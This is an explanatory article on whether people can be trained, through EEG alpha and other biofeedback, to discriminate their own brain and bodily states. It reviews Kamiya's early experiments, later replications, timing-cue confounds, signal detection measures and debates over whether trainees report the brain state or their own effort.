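# Neurofeedback and heartbeat training: can people be trained to introspect?

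## What feedback training is and what would count as introspection

In biofeedback training, people watch or listen to a live measurement of their own body, such as heart rate, skin temperature or the electrical activity of the brain, and learn from it. Biofeedback that measures brain activity is called neurofeedback. Clinicians use neurofeedback to treat disorders such as epilepsy. Since the late 1950s, experimental psychologists have also used it to study whether people can learn to tell, from the inside, what state their body or brain is in.

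In a trial from the early brain-wave experiments, a person rests in a dark, quiet room with eyes closed and electrodes on the scalp. Out of sight, an experimenter watches the electrode trace, in which a rhythm of about ten waves a second comes and goes. When a bell rings, the person says "A" if they think the rhythm is present and "B" if they think it is absent, and the experimenter tells them whether the answer matches the recording. The bell rings again some seconds later and the person answers again, at first only by guessing.

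The American psychologist Joe Kamiya devised this procedure. Kamiya (2011), in *The First Communications About Operant Conditioning of the EEG*, reprints a conference abstract from 1962 with the details: about five bells a minute at irregular intervals, half of them during the rhythm and half in its absence. (The answers in the abstract are "yes" and "no". "A" and "B" come from later accounts, among them Orne and Wilson (1978), in *On the Nature of Alpha Feedback Training*.)

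An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages at the scalp. The rhythm here is alpha, the part of the EEG between about 8 and 13 cycles a second, which is strongest when someone is awake and relaxed with eyes closed. It comes in bursts, between five and thirty a minute by Kamiya's count, and a burst may last from a few tenths of a second to fifteen seconds. No one sitting quietly with eyes shut had reported noticing anything that came and went with these bursts. That made alpha a good test case, because if people learned to give the right answers, the training would have given them an ability they had shown no sign of having.

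### Telling and controlling

Psychologists call the bell procedure discrimination training. The trainee reports which state they are in and hears after each report whether it was right. Kamiya took the idea from colleagues who worked with animals. In their experiments, an external signal, such as a light, marks when a response will earn a reward, and the animal learns to respond accordingly. Kamiya instead used a signal inside the trainee's body.

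In control training, the trainee instead tries to raise or lower the measured signal and is rewarded for success. This is the usual form of neurofeedback. In Kamiya's version, a tone stayed on as long as alpha exceeded a set amplitude, and people alone in the dark tried to keep it on. Frederick, Dunn and Collura (2015), in *Interactions Between Discrimination and Control of EEG Alpha*, describe the difference as one between observing a brain state and exercising the will over it. A person might well learn to raise a signal without being able to say whether it is high at a given moment.

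A rising signal is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session* (2026) compared people who received genuine feedback, sham feedback or no feedback while watching a display. Alpha rose in the same way in all three groups. Kamiya worried about this in 1958, so he had people switch between raising and lowering alpha every five minutes, because slow drift over a session cannot explain a signal that goes up and down on request.

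### What makes an answer right

In discrimination training, the recording determines which answers are correct. Kamiya had come from research on dreaming, which has no such standard for checking reports. People woken during rapid eye movements usually report a dream, but some deny having had one, and others report dreams when the recording showed no sign of any. Kamiya and a colleague, Johann Stoyva, concluded that the report and the recording are both imperfect indicators of a private event, and that agreement between them should raise our confidence that the event took place.

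Discrimination training, by contrast, does not give the trainee's report and the recording equal weight. When they disagree, the experimenter counts the report as wrong. This makes learning possible, but the experimenter can mark only statements about alpha, not statements about experience. Suppose a trainee answers "A" because their mind has gone calm. If alpha happens to be low at that moment, the answer counts as an error even though their mind really has gone calm.

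Experimenters also have to decide what level of alpha counts as "high". Frederick, Dunn and Collura used software that ranked the current strength of a trainee's alpha against the preceding minute, so "high" meant high for that person in that minute. A random number generator chose whether the next trial would be high or low. The software sounded a tone once alpha rose above the 70th percentile or fell below the 30th, as the trial required. The trainee pressed a key for "high" or "low" and heard at once whether that was correct. Orne and Wilson used a fixed threshold of 15 or 20 microvolts in their own feedback studies. With a fixed threshold, some people in a dark room show alpha almost continuously and others show none, so neither group has much to discriminate.

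### Chance, d-prime and confidence

With two possible answers and equal numbers of each kind of trial, guessing gives 50% correct on average. This is the chance level, which a score has to exceed. In a short run, a guesser can exceed it by luck. Someone who guesses at random will get 26 or more right out of 40 (65%) in about one run out of 25, but would practically never reach 65% over 400 trials.

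The chance level is not always 50%, and a mistake about it can hide a skill. In *Self-Prompted Discrimination and Operant Control of EEG Alpha* (Frederick, Heim and Dunn, 2019), trainees chose when to respond. When the target was a high-alpha state, they pressed a button when they believed they were in one, and after a correct press the target switched to low. Scores were significantly below 50% in 22 of 74 sessions, when about four would be expected by chance. This happened because alpha was still high just after a correct "high" press, and it took about three and a half seconds on average to cross to the other half of its range. For the last 13 participants, the researchers measured how much of the time alpha was in the half that the current trial required. It was there 44% of the time, so random pressing would score 44%. When they compared each session with its own measured chance level,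 the number of sessions significantly below chance fell from 11 of 31 to one, and the number significantly above it rose from 9 to 19.

Another weakness of percentage correct is that it mixes the ability to tell two states apart with the willingness to give a particular answer. Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, illustrates the difference with a man standing in a dark alley. A passer-by sees a vague shape and judges that the alley is empty. After hearing that a robber is on the run nearby, the same passer-by sees the same shape and judges that someone is there. The passer-by now needs less evidence to say yes, but their eyesight has not improved.

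Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that began with the evaluation of radar, separates the two. Its measure of the ability to tell states apart is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is an answer of "A" when alpha is present, and a false alarm is an answer of "A" when it is absent. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A trainee who says "A" at 80% of the bells with alpha and 30% of those without it has z values of 0.84 and −0.52, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.4. A more cautious trainee might say "A" at only 53% of the bells with alpha and 10% of those without. This trainee gets fewer answers right overall, 71.5% against 75%, but d′ is again about 1.4. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the states apart. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to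 measure metacognition* that d′ is free of bias only if the internal signals in the two conditions follow bell curves of equal width, an assumption that is usually acceptable for choices of this kind.

A second measure uses confidence ratings. The trainee rates how sure they are after each answer, and the experimenter checks whether the ratings are higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Fleming and Lau use "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well the ratings separate the two, and "metacognitive bias" for the general tendency to feel sure or unsure. A timid person who rates every answer as a guess may perform very well, but their ratings don't help identify the correct answers.

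A person can perform a task well and still have poor metacognitive sensitivity. Morales cites patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who did a visual task as well as other people, but whose metacognitive efficiency (their metacognitive sensitivity given how well they did the task) was reduced by half. A trainee like this would sort brain states well above chance but have little idea which of their answers were right. Confidence can reveal this only if the trainee performs above chance, because nobody can know which of their answers are right when all the correct ones are lucky guesses.

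### What philosophers require of introspection

A good score shows that a person can sort moments into the right classes. Whether they do so by introspection depends on what introspection is, and no simple definition has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out three conditions that nearly all philosophers of mind accept in some version:

- Introspection produces judgments about mental states or events, as opposed to the outside world or the non-mental parts of one's body.
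- It produces them about one's own mind only. Working out that one is angry from one's face in the mirror does not qualify, because the same method works on other people.
- It concerns one's mental life now or a moment ago. Someone who recalls what they were thinking on yesterday's walk is remembering.

In this minimal sense, to introspect is to judge one's own current mental state by a process that works only for oneself.

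Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must meet further conditions. Many require directness, which rules out the case of a person who sees a car twenty feet ahead and infers that they must be having a visual experience of a car. Many also require detection, meaning that the state existed before the judgment and helped to cause it. Someone who says in silent speech "I am now talking to myself in silent speech" is right, and knows it in a way nobody else could, but doesn't meet this condition because they made the statement true by saying it. Some philosophers also require effort, because they think introspection is a special act of reflection that does not run constantly in the background. Most theories of introspection satisfy at least two of these three conditions.

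Listening to the feedback does not count as introspection, because introspection has to work only on one's own mind, and anyone within earshot can learn the same thing from a tone that follows alpha. The Encyclopedia likewise lists reading one's own brain activity from a display among the ways of learning about a mind that work equally well on others. Any introspection would therefore have to be looked for when there is no feedback, either when the tone is off or, in discrimination training, after the bell rings and before the experimenter speaks.

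The requirement that the judgment be about something mental causes more trouble. A heartbeat is a muscle contraction, so someone who judges that their heart has just beaten is judging something about their body. They are using interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. The Encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with crossed arms: a person can introspect that their arms feel crossed, but not that they are crossed. By the same reasoning, "I feel a thump in my chest" can be an introspective report but "my heart just beat" cannot, and a heart recording can check the accuracy of only the second.

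A brain rhythm is a harder case, because alpha is a pattern of voltage and nobody in these experiments describes feeling a voltage. But alpha goes along with relaxed wakefulness and weakens when people picture a scene close up, and relaxing and picturing are mental activities. A trainee who has learned when to say "A" may therefore have learned to notice a kind of calm, which people can introspect on even though the electrodes measure something else. Kamiya went further and redefined introspection as "the discrimination of private correlates of physiological activity". That definition seems too broad, because almost any success in the training would count as introspection, and a private correlate of low alpha could be a tense muscle near the eye.

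### Four routes to a correct answer

Researchers in this field often equate awareness of a bodily process with the ability to discriminate it. This definition is convenient for measurement, but it groups together correct answers that come about in at least four different ways.

The trainee may perceive the target state (the bodily or brain state that the training is meant to make detectable) much as one notices a pain or a sound growing louder. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans (2020) describe a biofeedback theory of this kind, called awareness theory, in *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning*. On this view, the body produces faint sensations that normally pass unnoticed, and the external signal lets a trainee single them out and learn what they go with. If this view is right for alpha, very high and very low alpha should be easier to classify than values near the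 middle, just as Morales expects people to judge an intense pain more accurately than a slight one.

Or the trainee may sense something in the body that results from the target state or accompanies it. Kamiya's example of a physiological event with an obvious private correlate is the pulse, felt with a finger over an artery. For alpha, the most likely source of such a cue is the eyes. Some of Kamiya's trainees mentioned a slight tension around the eyes while lowering alpha, and activity in the system that moves the eyes suppresses the rhythm. A trainee who relies on this tension is feeling a muscle from the inside rather than sensing alpha itself. Experimenters can look for such cues by recording muscles, breathing and heart alongside the brain. Kamiya did so, and a preliminary analysis found none that explained the results. For the heart, the distinction between sensing the target and sensing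 its bodily effects is less sharp, because feeling a heartbeat may just be feeling a thump against the chest wall.

A trainee may also know the answer from what they have just done or tried to do. Picturing a scene lowers alpha, so a person who has just pictured one has good reason to say "B" without sensing anything else. Some of Kamiya's trainees seemed able to do the task only by deliberately alternating between visual images and relaxed inattention. This kind of knowledge is central to dual-process theory, which Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans present as a rival to awareness theory. On this theory, trainees try out mental strategies, use the feedback to find the ones that work, and monitor their sensations only when the strategies fail. The resulting knowledge may be introspective, but it is knowledge of the person's own effort or imagery, from which they then infer their alpha.

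Last, the person may get the answer from outside information. Alpha changes gradually, so when one bell closely follows another, the state has probably not changed, and repeating the last correct answer is likely to be right. Frederick, Dunn and Collura found a participant in earlier data who had reached a significant score this way when the prompts came four to eight seconds apart. They then set a minimum gap of about eight seconds and calculated that someone with a perfect sense of timing, but no access to their brain state, could still score 53.8%. The trained effect can be just as small. In a 2016 experiment from the same laboratory, the group average never rose above 55% in seven sessions of discrimination training. Participants in the 2015 study made little use of the timing, but a raw score alone is not enough to tell whether someone used it. *Conditional Discrimination of EEG Alpha*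 (Kuroda and Kawanabe, 2026) lists unequal numbers of high and low trials as another possible cue. Similarly, in heartbeat studies, a person who knows that a resting heart beats about seventy times a minute can produce a respectable count by estimating the seconds.

Cue-reading means getting the right answer from something that merely goes along with the target state, such as timing, a known average, one's own effort or, when the target is a brain rhythm, a muscle sensation. Trainees may well mix the routes, or start with deliberate effort and later rely on sensation, so a rising score doesn't show which route the training has built. It also doesn't show whether that route differs in kind from whatever people use when they notice, without an experimenter marking their answers, that they are in pain or are picturing a face.

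## Learning to tell when a brain rhythm is strong

Kamiya began discrimination training at the University of Chicago in 1958 and continued it after moving to San Francisco. In the 1962 abstract, Kamiya reports that six people learned to give nearly 100% correct answers after between 50 and 500 bells, which takes 10 to 100 minutes at five bells a minute. Luck can't explain these scores, because a guesser gets 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts. If the report is accurate, the trainees had some source of information about their alpha.

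The trainer was one possible source of clues, because a trainer who knows the answer can give it away, for instance by making the bell sound slightly different. In these first experiments, the trainer judged from the recording whether alpha was present and chose when to ring. An electronic filter that removed the other rhythms made this easier, but a device that could make the judgment automatically came only later. Kamiya checked for such clues by taking the bell away and asking people to call out when they thought they were in their "yes" or "no" state. According to the abstract, they could do that too, but it gives no score. A score would have been useful, because without a bell neither its sound nor its timing can provide clues.

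B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who had developed discrimination training with external signals, watched Kamiya run a session in the early 1960s. Skinner suggested that identifying the brain states automatically would improve the timing of the trials, and Kamiya replied that a device to do this was already under construction.

Kamiya admits to publishing little of this work. The abstract gives no session-by-session scores, no statistics, and no count of the people who started the training. Orne and Wilson, who relied on Kamiya's 1969 account, call the result anecdotal. In their retelling, "some" people reached 100% over several hours.

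### The 2012 replication

Several attempts to repeat Kamiya's result failed. Jon Frederick was the first to succeed, in 2012, and he later led the 2015 and 2019 experiments described in the previous section.

Frederick trained 106 people using software in place of a trainer. The program recorded two and a half minutes of resting EEG, then ran much the same task as the 2015 experiment. It prompted participants when their alpha was below the 30th or above the 70th percentile and gave immediate feedback. Within nine sessions, 75% of participants achieved a significant score, and scores improved with practice.

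Someone who is guessing would rarely get a significant score in a single session, but the chance of getting at least one grows with more sessions. Over nine sessions, it is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, at the usual 5% level and 1 − 0.99⁹, or 9%, at the 1% level. Frederick seems to have used the stricter level, since Frederick and colleagues counted the people who had reached it when they compared their 2015 results with those of 2012. By the seventh session of the 2012 study, 56% had reached it.

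A trainee could also pass using only part of a session's trials. In the 2015 paper's reanalysis of the 2012 data, sessions without a pass averaged 94 trials and passing runs averaged 49. A trainee may therefore have had about three tests per session, one on each half and one on the whole. With 27 tests at the 1% level, a guesser would pass at least once up to 24% of the time, which is still far below 75%.

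It is less clear which people the 75% refers to. The laboratory's later papers mention 40 successful participants, which is only 38% of the 106. Probably many people stopped before the ninth session, and the 75% is the actual or estimated success rate for those who continued. The number of passes is better evidence against luck because it doesn't depend on who dropped out. The reanalysis covers 92 passing runs by 36 people. Even if all 106 participants had trained for ten sessions, with three tests in each, guessing would have produced only about 32 passing runs.

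### How large the skill was

So the ability was real but small. Frederick and colleagues reported in 2019 that the best 40 of the 106 participants averaged below 52% in their third session and just under 57% by their tenth. A score of 57% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35, compared with 1.4 for the imaginary trainees in the previous section. The 17 people in the laboratory's 2016 experiment learned at a similar pace, averaging about 53% in their third session.

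An ability this small can produce a figure like 75%. Someone who classifies alpha correctly 57% of the time and answers 94 prompts per session will reach the 1% significance level in about 15% of sessions. Over nine sessions, that person has a more than 75% chance of reaching it at least once. The percentage of people who pass is therefore a poor measure of how well they can do the task.

The average score in the passing runs, 69.2%, is also misleading. In a run of 49 trials, a person needs 34 correct answers, or 69%, to reach the 1% level, so selecting only the runs that passed will produce an average of about that size. In sessions without a pass, the same people averaged 50.1%. If their ability had been a constant 57%, they would have averaged about 55% or 56% in those sessions. It seems more likely that most trainees could not do the task at all in most sessions, especially the early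 ones, and could do it fairly well in a few.

In the 2015 experiment, one of the six participants got 90% right in the fifth session, 48% in the sixth and 60% in the seventh. With about 40 trials in a session, 90% is not luck, but whatever made it possible was gone by the next session. The experiment as a whole is weak evidence. Five of its 39 sessions were statistically significant at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce about two on average, and five or more about 4% of the time.

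A break in training may have contributed to this instability. The five successful sessions came an average of 4.4 days after the previous session, and the others an average of 8.1 days after. Frederick had found a similar advantage for shorter breaks in 2012.

Frederick's trainees also had help that the 1962 abstract does not mention. Before starting, they read that high alpha usually goes with a quiet or empty mind and low alpha with imagination, intention or inner speech, though they were also told to trust their own experience at least as much. Kamiya asked people only to answer according to how they felt when the bell rang. If Kamiya's trainees really reached nearly 100% without such hints, the gap between the two results is even harder to explain.

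### What made alpha easier to judge

Part of the explanation may be that Frederick's trainees had a harder task. Frederick varied the way the software measured alpha and compared the scores:

- Trainees did better when alpha was below the 10th or above the 90th percentile than when it was near the 30th or 70th.
- They did better when the software averaged alpha over two or four seconds than over one second.
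- They did better when it measured a band five cycles a second wide around the person's own alpha peak than when it measured a band one cycle wide.
- They did better when it used the absolute size of alpha than when it used alpha's size relative to the rest of the EEG.

The signals that are easiest to recognize are also the rarest, so prompting only during extreme or long-lasting alpha gives the trainee fewer chances to learn. To get three or four prompts a minute, the 2015 experiment had to use two-second averages and moderate cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles. Kamiya's trainer instead chose moments when an alpha burst was visibly present or visibly absent. That may have given Kamiya's trainees clearer cases to learn from, but it can hardly explain the whole difference between 57% and nearly 100%.

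Frederick takes these results as a sign that alpha discrimination resembles a sense. Bright flashes are easier to see than dim ones, and long tones are easier to hear than very short ones. If people perceive alpha in some way, strong and lasting differences should also be easier to judge than slight and brief ones. In 2019 Frederick and colleagues suggested that the perception may be indirect, like the spots of light people see when they press on a closed eyelid. The light increases with the pressure, although the person doesn't see the pressure itself.

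The results suggest that trainees were responding to something that varies in degree along with alpha, but several things other than alpha would fit. If tension around the eyes suppresses alpha, more tension probably suppresses it more, so a trainee who felt the tension would also find extreme cases easiest. So would a trainee who knew how hard they had just tried to picture a scene. The comparison with a sense therefore doesn't show which of the routes described earlier the trainees were using.

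### The timing cue

The timing of the prompts can also help a trainee who senses nothing. The software chooses at random whether the next trial will be high or low, then waits for alpha to meet the requirement. If the last trial was high and the next is low, the prompt can't come until alpha has fallen. A quick prompt therefore suggests that the right answer is the same as last time, and a slow one suggests that it has changed. Someone who answers on this basis will score above chance without any sense of their alpha.

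Orne and Wilson warned of this in 1978, as Frederick and colleagues recount, in relation to fixed thresholds. Such thresholds may also give participants clues in another way. If alpha rises over a session, as it did in *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session*, high prompts will tend to come sooner and low prompts later. Frederick hoped to avoid the problem by ranking alpha against recent values, so that the thresholds moved with it, but this only reduced the timing cue. The participant mentioned earlier who reached a significant score by exploiting short gaps trained in the same laboratory, though on a faster rhythm of 14 to 18 cycles a second.

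To measure how much the cue could help, Frederick and colleagues grouped the trials by the length of the gap before them and counted how often the correct answer was the same as on the previous trial. In the unsuccessful sessions of 2015, it was the same 54.3% of the time after the shortest gaps, which lasted 8.1 seconds. Always repeating the last correct answer after these gaps would beat guessing by 4.3 percentage points. These trials made up 17.8% of the total, so this would add about 0.8 points to the overall score. After gaps longer than 45 seconds, the answer was the same only 26.6% of the time, so always switching would beat guessing by 23.4 points. But only 3.8% of trials followed such gaps, so this would add just 0.9 points. The gains across all gap lengths add up to 3.8 points, which gives the maximum of 53.8% mentioned in the previous section.

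That maximum applies only to the sessions in which people failed. In the successful sessions of 2015, the correct answer stayed the same 83.6% of the time after the shortest gaps, and someone who used timing perfectly would have scored 63.6%. The average score in those sessions was 67.0%, so timing could in principle have produced most of the success. The researchers therefore also estimated how much trainees actually gained from timing, by checking whether they tended to repeat their answers at the gaps where repeating was more likely to be correct.

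| Sessions or runs | Average score | Highest score from timing alone | Points gained from timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, unsuccessful | 50.1% | 53.1% | about 0 |
| 2012, successful | 69.2% | 53.3% | 0.9 |
| 2015, unsuccessful | 49.5% | 53.8% | about 0 |
| 2015, successful | 67.0% | 63.6% | 2.0 |

The gains were small because trainees used the cue badly. In the unsuccessful sessions, they tended to repeat the last correct answer after short and medium gaps, when this helped them little or not at all. After the longest gaps, when switching would have helped, they showed no clear tendency either way.

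Six of the 36 successful people in the 2012 data had suspiciously large gains of between 3 and 12 points, much more than the average. Without those gains, two of the six would no longer reach the 5% level, and two more would fall between the 5% and 1% levels. One of the six scored 73.5%, of which timing could explain 11.3 points. Another scored 94.1%, of which timing could explain at most 11.9 points, so that person would pass easily without the cue. Timing can therefore account for a few of the successes but not for most of them.

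The 2015 data are harder to judge, because only four people succeeded and timing carried so much more information in their good sessions, accounting for 10.3 points of one 69% score. In these sessions, trainees were much better at recognising that nothing had changed than at noticing a change. They gave the right answer 82.7% of the time when it was the same as on the previous trial, but only 52.8% of the time when it had changed. If "same as last time" counts as the answer to detect, the hit rate is 82.7% and the false-alarm rate 47.2%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0, so they were not just repeating themselves. The researchers point out that favouring the previous answer could be an honest strategy, because a person who feels no different from a moment ago has good reason to give the same answer again.

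They also have an explanation for the stronger timing cue. Before each discrimination task, the 2015 trainees had spent 20 minutes learning to raise and lower their alpha, which the 2012 trainees had not. In their good sessions, the 2015 trainees may have kept their alpha steady, so that a trial of the same kind as the last could begin almost immediately. If so, part of their apparent skill at telling high alpha from low may be skill at controlling it.

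Lengthening the minimum gap to about eight seconds did not solve the problem. The laboratory has since changed its software to lengthen the minimum gap automatically whenever short gaps start to favour one kind of answer.

### A test from a second laboratory

Until 2026, nearly all the detailed evidence that people can learn to discriminate alpha came from Frederick's laboratory. Kuroda and Kawanabe, of the Japanese research institute ATR, object that accuracy in the 2012 replication was only slightly above chance and that timing and other cues may have contributed to it. They designed a version of the task without those cues and reported it in *Conditional discrimination of electroencephalogram alpha amplitudes in humans* (September 2026).

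In their experiment, the trainee watches a bar that moves up and down with changes in alpha. On some trials the bar rises when alpha rises, and on others it falls when alpha rises. The trainee has to say which kind of trial it is. Because an upward movement can mean that alpha is rising or falling, the trainee must compare the movement with some private sign of what their alpha is doing. The bar is visible for the same length of time on every trial, so the trainee can't use the length of the wait as a clue.

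Three of the five people with usable data succeeded. This is the best evidence so far that the ability doesn't depend on timing or on one laboratory's methods. Five people are too few to show much about how common the ability is, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Kuroda and Kawanabe describe their 60% as similar to Kamiya's success rate, which implies that a good number of Kamiya's trainees failed, although the 1962 abstract mentions only the six who learned.

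The moving bar may give the trainee another way to find the answer. Orne and Wilson describe an experiment in which nine people sat in total darkness and tried to spot a very faint light. Their alpha dropped steeply as soon as they started looking, well before the light came on, and in several of them it fell almost to zero. Trying to hear a very faint sound had little effect. A trainee who discovers this could strain to see some detail of the bar, which should lower alpha, and watch which way the bar moves. They would then answer correctly because they knew what they had just done with their eyes, without sensing their alpha.

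## Do people report the brain state or their own effort?

A trainee who strains their eyes to lower alpha and then says that alpha is low is reporting something they did. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about how much trained discrimination works this way. Some think feedback teaches people to notice faint inner signs of a bodily state. Others think people learn how to change the state, and that when they seem to detect it, they are only reporting what they have been trying to do.

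### Awareness first or effort first

The psychologist Jasper Brener developed awareness theory in the 1970s. He held that people cannot control a bodily response at will until feedback has made them aware of it. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans compare this to a deaf person learning to speak by using sight and touch in place of hearing.

*Operant conditioning and discrimination of alpha* (Cott, Pavloski and Black, 1981) defines awareness as the ability to use a response as a cue for a choice, so "aware" again means only "able to discriminate."

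Black, Cott and Pavloski argued in 1977 that people who successfully discriminate a state are probably only reporting their own effort to change it. Lacroix argued the same in 1981.

Lacroix built this effort account into the dual-process theory described earlier, in which learners turn to their sensations only when nothing they try has any effect. If they then find a sensation that rises and falls with the feedback, they guess which part of the body it comes from and go back to trying things that might affect that part.

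Awareness theory is easier to apply to the heart than to the brain, because people can sometimes feel their heartbeat, while the brain has no receptors for its own activity. Brener's account applies to alpha only if the rhythm, or whatever causes it, affects what the trainee experiences. The effort account requires only that people know what they are trying to do.

The two accounts predict different effects of training. If Brener is right, people who have learned to discriminate a state should find it easier to control, and nobody should be able to control a state they can't discriminate. If the effort account is right, control comes first, because a trainee who can't yet change alpha has nothing useful to report. Discrimination training should then do little for control, unless the trainee happens to discover a strategy that works.

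The effort account also limits how high trainees can score. Suppose a trainee is always trying either to raise or to lower alpha, and alpha matches their aim at 65% of the prompts. If they report only what they are trying to do, they will be right 65% of the time. To do better, they need some other information.

People who are good at control are also good at discrimination, and control training improves discrimination, but both findings fit either account. Brener too would expect the training to help, because people would become more aware of a state after hours of feedback about it. Earlier experiments listed by Frederick and colleagues found this improvement for heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance and a brain rhythm of 12 to 15 cycles a second.

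There is less evidence of the reverse effect, though it has been reported for heart rate and for the blood vessels of the head. Kamiya noticed that people who had learned to discriminate the alpha rhythm then controlled it better than newcomers did, but Frederick and colleagues call this report anecdotal because he gave no figures. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans point out that other experiments found people who could control a signal without being able to discriminate it, which is hard to reconcile with Brener's theory.

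The 2015 alpha experiment shows how hard it is to keep effort out of a discrimination task. All five successful discrimination sessions came on days when the person's control of alpha was among their three best. Only four people contributed to this result, and discrimination and control both improved with practice, so they could have risen together without one depending on the other. But Frederick and colleagues had also suggested to participants that, if no prompt came for about 30 seconds, they could change their mental state to see whether that brought one. Someone who followed this advice might start picturing a scene, hear the prompt a few seconds later, and answer correctly knowing only that they had started picturing a scene.

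### Judging a shift one has just produced

Boris Kotchoubey and colleagues in Tübingen studied the same question with slow cortical potentials, which are shifts in scalp voltage lasting from about half a second to several seconds. A negative shift means cells in the cortex are closer to firing, and it grows as a person pays more attention or prepares to act. A positive shift usually goes with slower or poorer performance.

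Kotchoubey's group used feedback to train patients to produce these shifts. In separate probe sessions, the patients produced a shift and then estimated how well they had done. Their estimates matched the recordings better as training went on, and patients with better control gave more accurate estimates. An earlier account of this research in *Brain-Computer Communication*, by Kübler, Kotchoubey and colleagues (2001), describes 22 patients whose epilepsy had resisted treatment. After 30 sessions, only those who had gained reliable long-term control could tell whether they had just produced a negative or a positive shift.

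Kotchoubey's group considered two ways in which patients might have judged the shifts indirectly. One was by tensing or relaxing a muscle and going by how that felt, but the group reported in 2002 that changes in muscle tone did not explain the match between estimates and recordings. Related work also makes the muscle explanation less likely. Kübler and colleagues describe four people with severe or total paralysis who all learned to control their slow potentials. In studies of healthy students, those who described concentrating, stopping their thoughts or mentally preparing to move tended to improve, while relaxing the muscles or changing the breathing hindered improvement.

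Patients might instead have been judging how alert they had been. Negative shifts grow with attention, so someone who noticed their mind drifting could guess that the shift had been less negative. Kotchoubey's group concluded that simple monitoring of alertness could not explain the estimates either.

Neither argument rules out the possibility that people are reporting their own effort. A patient who has just stopped a train of thought can know that they did so, even if their muscles stayed relaxed and they were equally alert. If anything, the evidence on strategies makes this explanation more plausible, because it suggests that people control these potentials by doing something mental, and people often know what they are doing mentally. One of the paralysed patients imagined carrying something heavy up a hill and letting go of it at the top, and could presumably say afterwards whether they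 had let go.

Another experiment that Kübler and colleagues describe also suggests that knowing what to try matters. Researchers told one group of healthy people to imagine scenes in which they were about to move, such as waiting for the ball to come back in a game of tennis. They told a second group only to follow the feedback carefully. The first group learned faster for the first four sessions, but the second had caught up by the fifth.

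Patients reporting their own effort could even produce the main results of the Tübingen study. In the system that the laboratory built for paralysed patients, one of two rectangles on a screen lights up, and the patient moves a cursor into it by producing a negative or a positive shift. The four patients moved it to the correct rectangle between 65% and 90% of the time, so a patient who just named the rectangle they had been aiming for would have been right about the shift equally often. If the epilepsy patients also knew which shift they were supposed to produce, reporting it would have led to the pattern Kotchoubey's group found, in which answers became more accurate as control improved and only patients with good control did well.

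One way to separate the explanations is to compare only trials on which the patient had the same aim. If a patient aims for a positive shift twenty times, and the ten attempts they rate highest produced larger shifts than the other ten, then knowing the aim can't explain why the ratings were accurate. This test requires graded ratings. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans mention a study that collected them, in which people moved a cursor with their brain activity and rated its position from 1 to 10 before seeing it. Even with a good result, people might still be judging by their effort, because they may know that they tried harder on some attempts or that a stray thought spoiled one.

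### Which skill carries over

Frederick, Heim and colleagues (2016) directly tested whether learning to control EEG alpha helps people discriminate it, and vice versa, in *Generalization of skills between operant control and discrimination of EEG alpha*. One group had seven sessions of control training followed by three of discrimination training. Another had the same training in the opposite order, and a third split seven sessions equally between the two tasks.

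Control training helped with discrimination. Participants who had learned to control alpha went on to average 81% correct in the discrimination task, a d′ of about 1.8 if they were equally good at recognising high and low alpha. Discrimination training, in which the group average never rose above 55% (a d′ of about 0.25), did not improve control. The third group did no better at either task than the other two.

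The 81% figure excludes everyone who failed to learn control, so it is not what a typical trainee could expect. Some of those who succeeded may also have been unusually good at both tasks from the start. But Frederick and colleagues selected these people for their control, not their discrimination scores, so the figure isn't inflated the way the 69% average from the 2012 study was.

We would expect a result this large if people report their own effort. Someone who has spent seven sessions learning to raise and lower alpha can hold it high, wait for the prompt and answer "high". They may even score better than their control of alpha would suggest, because the software prompts them only when alpha is clearly high or clearly low, and not when it sometimes drifts towards the middle of its range despite their efforts.

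Brener's theory can also explain the 81%. The feedback in control training followed alpha continuously, while the discrimination task gave only about three prompts a minute, so people who started with control training had far more chances to learn how high and low alpha feel.

Discrimination training did not improve control, although Brener would expect awareness to help. This looks like better evidence against him, but it is limited because people who score 55% have hardly become aware of anything and so had little awareness to carry over. Frederick and colleagues recognised this problem and looked for a faster way to teach discrimination.

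### Letting the trainee choose the moment

In the 2019 experiment described earlier, trainees chose when to press the button after a recorded voice announced a "high trial" or a "low trial". The researchers used this design because they suspected that most rises and falls in alpha make no difference to what a person experiences, in which case a computer that prompts whenever alpha is high or low will often do so when there is nothing to notice. An earlier case study had made the approach look promising, as one person went from 68% in the first session to 81% in the eleventh.

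In the 2019 experiment, 29 people (the discrimination group) alternated between this task and control training in ten-minute blocks, while 22 others did only control training. Both groups had up to three 40-minute sessions. In the discrimination group, 22 people completed all three, and their average score rose from 50.8% to 56.4%.

Discrimination training seemed to help people control their alpha, but only briefly. After their first block of it, people's alpha was 10.8% higher when they were trying to raise it than when they were trying to lower it. In the group with control training only, the difference at the same point was 0.7%. However, the control-only group had fallen from 11.1% at the start of the session, while the discrimination group had risen only from 6.7%. People may have tired of doing the same task for half an hour, and a change of task may have been enough to prevent this.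 The groups did not differ significantly in any of the four comparisons in later sessions.

The experiment is more useful as a test of the effort account. Trainees in this task are openly trying to change their alpha, and the researchers can measure how well they succeed. Suppose a trainee knows they are trying to reach high alpha but doesn't know whether they have reached it. They have no reason to press at one moment rather than another, so their score should equal the share of the time alpha is in the required half of its range. This is the baseline described earlier, which averaged 44.0%.

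Nineteen of the 31 sessions beat this baseline, and 12 of the 13 trainees had at least one such session. Chance alone would produce one or two. The researchers concluded that trainees were aware of more than their own effort.

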